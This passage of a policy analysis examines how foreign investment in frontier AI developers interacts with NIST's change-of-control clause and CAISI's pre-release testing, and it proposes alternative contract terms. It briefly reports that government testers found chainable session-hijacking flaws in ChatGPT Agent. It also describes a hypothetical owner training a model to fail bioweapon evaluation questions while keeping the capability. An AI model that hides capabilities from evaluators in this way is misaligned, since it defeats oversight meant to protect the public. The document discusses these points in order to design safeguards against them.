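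GIC, which invests Singapore's government reserves, has a much smaller share of Anthropic. Chong (2026) reported in *‘IPO and beyond’* that a GIC executive called the fund one of Anthropic's largest investors after it joined three funding rounds in less than a year, and that GIC plans to stay invested. It paid more than $4.5 billion for a stake of about 1 percent after Anthropic's stock-market listing in November, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch article. Baillie Gifford, a Scottish fund manager, invested $1.5 billion.

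State-backed investors from the Gulf have bought into all three developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before the merger and that its stake had become SpaceX shares. That investment equals about a quarter of 1 percent of the merged company's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion. The other Gulf funds' percentage stakes are harder to establish.

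None of these accounts mentions a board seat or special voting rights for SoftBank or GIC. A private investment contract could still contain such rights.

### Shares without control

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, so anyone who buys most of the shares can replace the board. OpenAI and Anthropic have both separated majority share ownership from the power to choose the board.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 so that a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the business and can remove them at any time. The foundation's power comes from special rights, not its stake, which was about 26 percent at the time. SoftBank could buy another 40 percent from other investors and still have no right to choose a director. Nobody can buy the foundation, because it has no shares. A foreign group that wanted control would have to persuade the foundation to give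 up its rights, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed the restructuring, would almost certainly look into it.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and a company through which the seven co-founders hold a single special share. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three. The founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote but no right to profits. Existing trustees, not shareholders, choose new trustees.

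Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent, but their shares carry no general voting rights. Such shares usually gain those rights if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A foreign fund that bought Amazon's stake would therefore have more power than Amazon has now, though still not much.

The table shows roughly what a foreign buyer would get from different purchases. It assumes that Amazon's and Google's 28 percent is the only non-voting stock, which leaves 72 percent with votes. A buyer with 1 percent of the company would have 1/72 of the ordinary votes, or about 0.7 percent of all votes (1/72 × 49.9%). Other suppliers also hold some non-voting shares, so the first three voting figures are slightly low.

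| Purchase | Share of the company | Share of the general vote | Directors the buyer could elect alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stake the size of GIC's | 1% | 0.7% | None |
| Amazon's whole stake | 14.6% | 8.4% | None |
| A majority consisting only of voting shares | 60% | 41.6% | None |
| Every voting share except the founders' | 72% | 49.9% | None |

Nobody can take over Anthropic just by buying shares on the stock market. It is less clear who controls the company, because the founders can decide most shareholder votes but the trust elects most of the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

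Suppose a foreign company acquired the founders' share. The company could block most decisions that need a shareholder vote, which would probably count as control under the CFIUS definition. But it would elect only three of seven directors, so Anthropic could reasonably argue that the trust still had control. NIST's contract would do little to settle the question.

The SpaceX case is simpler. Before the company listed in June 2026, Elon Musk owned less than half of it but held most of the votes through shares with extra voting power, so a Gulf fund with a fraction of 1 percent could not outvote him.

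### Small stakes and board seats

A small, passive state holding such as GIC's would not trigger NIST's clause, because an investor with 0.7 percent of the votes cannot decide anything important and so has not gained control. It is less clear whether the investor is really passive. GIC's head of technology investment said the fund uses its global network to support Anthropic's expansion, which sounds like ordinary help from an investor. An investor with a private right to approve the next chief executive would not be passive.

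The holding could still create paperwork, because CRADA partners must also report partial ownership by a foreign government. A listed developer might have a dozen sovereign funds among its shareholders, some of which trade its shares every week. It would have to decide whether each fund counts as a foreign government, and it would not learn of many purchases within thirty days.

A large investor from an allied country probably would not trigger the clause either, even with a board seat. SoftBank's position is very close to the official CFIUS example of an investor with 13 percent of the votes and one board seat but not control. If OpenAI gave SoftBank a seat with only the standard minority protections, NIST would have a weak argument that control had changed.

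The main doubt concerns SoftBank's other dealings with OpenAI. According to Singh, SoftBank has committed billions of dollars to data centres that OpenAI expects to use. A director who represents a company that both owns shares in OpenAI and funds data centres for it may be very persuasive, even if the other directors are free to disagree. SoftBank has also raised a $10 billion loan with safeguards tied to its OpenAI shares. If a lender ended up with those shares, OpenAI would have a large investor it did not choose, but the 13 percent stake would bring the lender no closer to control than it brings SoftBank.

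Anthropic has similar ties to its suppliers, most of them American. TSMC Partners, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, was among the buyers of its non-voting shares in November. Anthropic also has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing. Zinner points out that some suppliers have contractual rights over financing, deliveries and unpaid rent, but that this does not show they have used those rights to pressure the company. A count of votes would not capture this kind of influence, and in most cases NIST's clause would not cover it either.

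### A stock-market listing

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November 2026, and SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Parekh (2026) says in *AI* that OpenAI may follow in 2027. Thousands of foreign pension funds, banks and individuals can now own part of a frontier developer, and many will do so through index funds without noticing.

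A stock market listing that brought in many foreign shareholders would not trigger the clause. Even if foreigners bought 60 percent of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares, they would have only about 30 percent of the general vote. More importantly, they would have no common plan, and under the CFIUS definition, unrelated foreign investors do not have control just because their combined vote is large.

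Funds that seem unrelated might answer to the same government or agree privately to vote together. This would matter more at a developer with one vote per share, where a foreign state could build up a dominant position through funds that each looked harmless. Even then, the word "transferred" in NIST's clause would be a poor description of that buildup.

Large investors are easier to identify if a developer's shares are publicly listed, because US securities law generally requires anyone who holds more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose the stake. A private developer's shareholder list can stay confidential, however large the stakes.

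### Takeovers and resales

Suppose a South Korean electronics group buys 60 percent of an American AI developer whose shares each carry one vote. The clause was written for this kind of event. Control passes to a foreign company when the purchase closes, and NIST may end its agreement with the developer that day. South Korea's alliance with the United States makes NIST less likely to end the agreement, but NIST still has the right to.

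Special voting rights make it uncertain whether the clause would apply to a foreign buyer of a majority stake. Buying 60 percent of OpenAI would not give the buyer control unless the foundation gave up its powers, and buying 60 percent of Anthropic would not unless the founders and the trust gave up theirs. A serious buyer would presumably negotiate a merger in which they did, and the clause would then apply. But NIST would hear of such a merger months ahead and could end the agreement by ordinary notice instead.

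Whether the clause applies depends on who controls a company, not where it operates. Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by Alphabet, Google's American parent company. If DeepMind's British company signed a CRADA, it would tick the box for companies organised under foreign law but could still certify that no foreign company controlled it. If Alphabet then sold DeepMind to a British group, the clause would apply even if DeepMind's staff and offices stayed the same. When SpaceX acquired xAI, control passed from one American owner to another, so the clause would not have applied.

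Suppose the Korean group then sells the developer to an Emirati state fund. If the developer was already Korean-owned when it signed its agreement with NIST, the clause clearly covers the sale. If it was American-owned at signing, the developer could argue from the 2018 template's awkward wording that the clause does not cover sales between foreign owners, though NIST would probably win.

Read literally, the clause would also apply in some cases where the same people in Seoul stay in charge. For example, the Korean group might move the developer from a Dutch holding company to a Singaporean one for tax reasons, which would pass direct control to a different foreign company. NIST could ignore the change.

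### Taking the model and leaving the company

An AI company's most valuable assets are its models' weights and the few researchers who know how to build the next model, and both can leave the company without any change in its ownership. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

The clause would not apply if a developer licensed its weights to a foreign company or if that company hired the developer's best people, though such deals can come close to a takeover. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its chief executive, and agreed to pay about $650 million, largely for a licence to Inflection's models. Even if Microsoft had been a foreign company, a clause about control would probably not have applied, because Inflection continued to operate with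 the same shareholders.

It is unclear whether a very broad deal would give a foreign company control of the developer. An exclusive licence might let the company decide what the developer builds next or whom else it may work with, and CFIUS recognises that a contract can give control. An ordinary licence does not give control, and an employee's resignation certainly does not.

The hiring could harm NIST more than the licence. The weights come from the developer, so licensing them reveals none of NIST's own secrets. But a researcher who has spent two years discussing dangerous capabilities with government evaluators takes that knowledge to the new employer, and ending the agreement would not prevent that. A duty of confidentiality on participants might help a little, if NIST could detect breaches.

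### What testing gives each side

How much the clause matters to a developer's agreement with CAISI depends on what the two sides exchange. In 2025, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in the companies' AI systems (NIST, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, 2025). Both companies then published accounts of the improvements they had made. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take over the session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

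Findings like these are worth protecting until the developer fixes the flaws. After that they are much less useful to an attacker, although another company's product may have a similar weakness.

Test methods stay valuable for longer. If a foreign owner knew which questions CAISI uses to check whether a model can help with biological weapons, it could train the model to fail those questions while keeping the ability. It could also learn which dangers American officials take seriously and which they have not thought of. An engineer could pick up a good deal of this from a year of regular calls, without seeing a secret document.

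In return, the government gets early access to models, so it can discover a dangerous ability while there is still time to delay the release or warn other agencies. The hypothetical sensor company mainly wanted NIST's help, but with a frontier model, the government may need the developer more than the reverse.

### Losing sight of the model

Terminating the agreement could end testing just when officials have most reason to worry about a developer's owner. Suppose a foreign group completes its purchase of a developer in September, and the developer plans to release a new model in October. If CAISI ends the testing agreement in September, it gives up its chance to examine the model before release.

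CAISI could still test the released model as an ordinary customer, and the UK institute might keep its own access and share what it was allowed to. But customers get the model late and with all its safeguards, so testing it that way is a poor substitute if officials want to know what the model can do without those safeguards.

Termination is also a weak threat to an AI developer. The sensor company would not want to lose NIST's scientists and licence options. An AI developer would lose some useful security advice, but it would also avoid tests that take up staff time and can produce embarrassing results. An owner with something to hide might welcome termination.

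The simplest reply to this objection is that NIST does not have to use the clause, so CAISI could keep testing. The objection would be much more serious if termination were automatic. But the clause only lets NIST choose between continuing and stopping, and if CAISI should nearly always continue, the clause adds very little to a testing agreement.

CAISI could also use the prospect of termination to renegotiate. It might ask the developer to keep foreign managers away from test results, for example, or to name an American executive as the only contact. This could work if the owner wants to sell to federal agencies and needs their goodwill, but it is unlikely to work if the owner would prefer to avoid the tests.

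Leaving the clause out would not guarantee access either, because the testing is voluntary. If CAISI's agreements have exit terms like those in NIST's other contracts, a new owner could leave on thirty days' notice. It could also stay in the agreement and hand over each model only a week before release, which would satisfy a loosely written promise but leave little time for testing.

As a condition of clearing a purchase, CFIUS could in principle require the developer to keep giving CAISI its models before release and to limit what the foreign parent learns about the tests. The developer would then have a legal duty to cooperate, even if its new owner objected. CFIUS can also review some minority investments that give the investor a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a role in important decisions. This power covers investments in companies with critical technology or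 large amounts of sensitive personal data, which would very likely include a frontier developer.

A passive 1 percent stake in a developer would normally fall outside CFIUS's authority, as would hiring the developer's researchers. Where it did have authority, CFIUS would still have to think of asking for continued testing, and its confidentiality rules might make consulting CAISI harder.

Export controls can stop an American developer from sending certain technical information to its foreign parent, even while testing continues. They can also keep a model in the country, but they do not give CAISI any right to examine it. Their coverage of AI models has been unsettled. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. In May, just before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind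 the rule.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to invoke the clause in a testing agreement, but a weak reason to omit it. The sensitive exchange could be so dangerous, and the new owner so hostile, that stopping immediately would be worth the loss of access. In all other cases, an agency would want a less drastic option.

### Terms that would fit better

The four changes assessed below are analysis, not official proposals, although agencies already use versions of several of them.

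A developer could promise to tell CAISI when it signs a deal that would give a foreign investor a board seat, a veto, non-public technical information or, say, 10 percent of the votes. Suppose a foreign group signs a contract on 1 March 2027 to buy the developer and completes the purchase on 1 September. Under the thirty-day rule in NIST's template, the developer could wait until 1 October to report the purchase. If it had to report within ten days of signing, CAISI would know by 11 March and have nearly six months to prepare before the purchase was completed.

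Requiring advance notice is probably the most valuable change relative to the burden it imposes. NASA's award terms and the Energy Department's Genesis Mission agreement both require some form of it. The size of purchase that triggers notice matters, however. The Genesis agreement sets no minimum for purchases by countries of concern. A small project team can manage that, but having no minimum would be unworkable for a listed company if the rule covered every foreign buyer. A developer would also reasonably want CAISI to keep an unannounced deal confidential.

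CAISI could reserve a right to suspend its sharing of methods, test questions, detailed results and anything from other agencies while the developer continues to provide models. It would still report serious flaws in the developer's products, because leaving them unfixed would harm ordinary users.

This answers the objection about lost oversight better than a right to terminate does, but it is hard to do. If CAISI sends its questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer can record them. CAISI could avoid this by running the model on government computers, but developers guard their weights closely and might refuse. CAISI and OpenMined are studying methods meant to keep both the model and the questions confidential, which would be very useful here if they work on large models.

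The agreement would also need to stop the new owner from withdrawing. A developer could promise to continue the testing for six months after a change of control, or until it has released its next major model. Some developers might not sign a voluntary agreement on those terms. If one signed and its new owner then refused to cooperate, a court might not act before the release. CFIUS could strengthen the promise by making it a condition of the purchase.

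A redesigned clause could treat foreign buyers differently depending on their country. It could suspend sensitive exchange automatically if the buyer came from a listed country, and let CAISI decide in all other cases. In the small-business research act of April 2026, Congress chose a similar country-based rule for new awards.

Allied investors would benefit from the certainty. SoftBank, for example, would know that a larger stake in OpenAI would not automatically interrupt testing. But Japan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Saudi Arabia are not on the Genesis list, so it would cover none of the best-known foreign investors in frontier developers. The list would help CAISI respond quickly to a Chinese takeover, but it would be of little use if officials worried that a fund from a friendly country had agreed to share what it learns with someone else. CAISI should therefore be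 able to react whether or not an investor's country is on the list, and use the list only to decide how fast.

The trigger would also have to cover private companies based in a listed country, which the Genesis wording covers poorly, and money that reaches the developer through a fund. Otherwise a buyer could avoid the trigger with little paperwork.

**Returning or destroying material.** A developer could promise to return or delete CAISI's test questions, unpublished methods and confidential reports if it came under foreign control, and to certify that it had done so. Ideally it would do both before a sale closed, while the old managers were still in charge. NIST's food-testing agreement has a similar rule for materials that NIST provides.

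The duty to delete material is easy to meet, but engineers would still know what they learned from it. If the developer has trained a model on the test questions, deleting the file does not remove what the model learned from them. A promise never to train on the questions, in force from the first day of the agreement, would be more useful than a promise to delete them later.

The new owner would probably ask CAISI to delete material too, and could fairly expect it to delete any copy of the model's weights, which might be worth billions of dollars. But CAISI should insist on keeping its own test results, because if the testing later stopped, they would be the government's best information about what the model could do.
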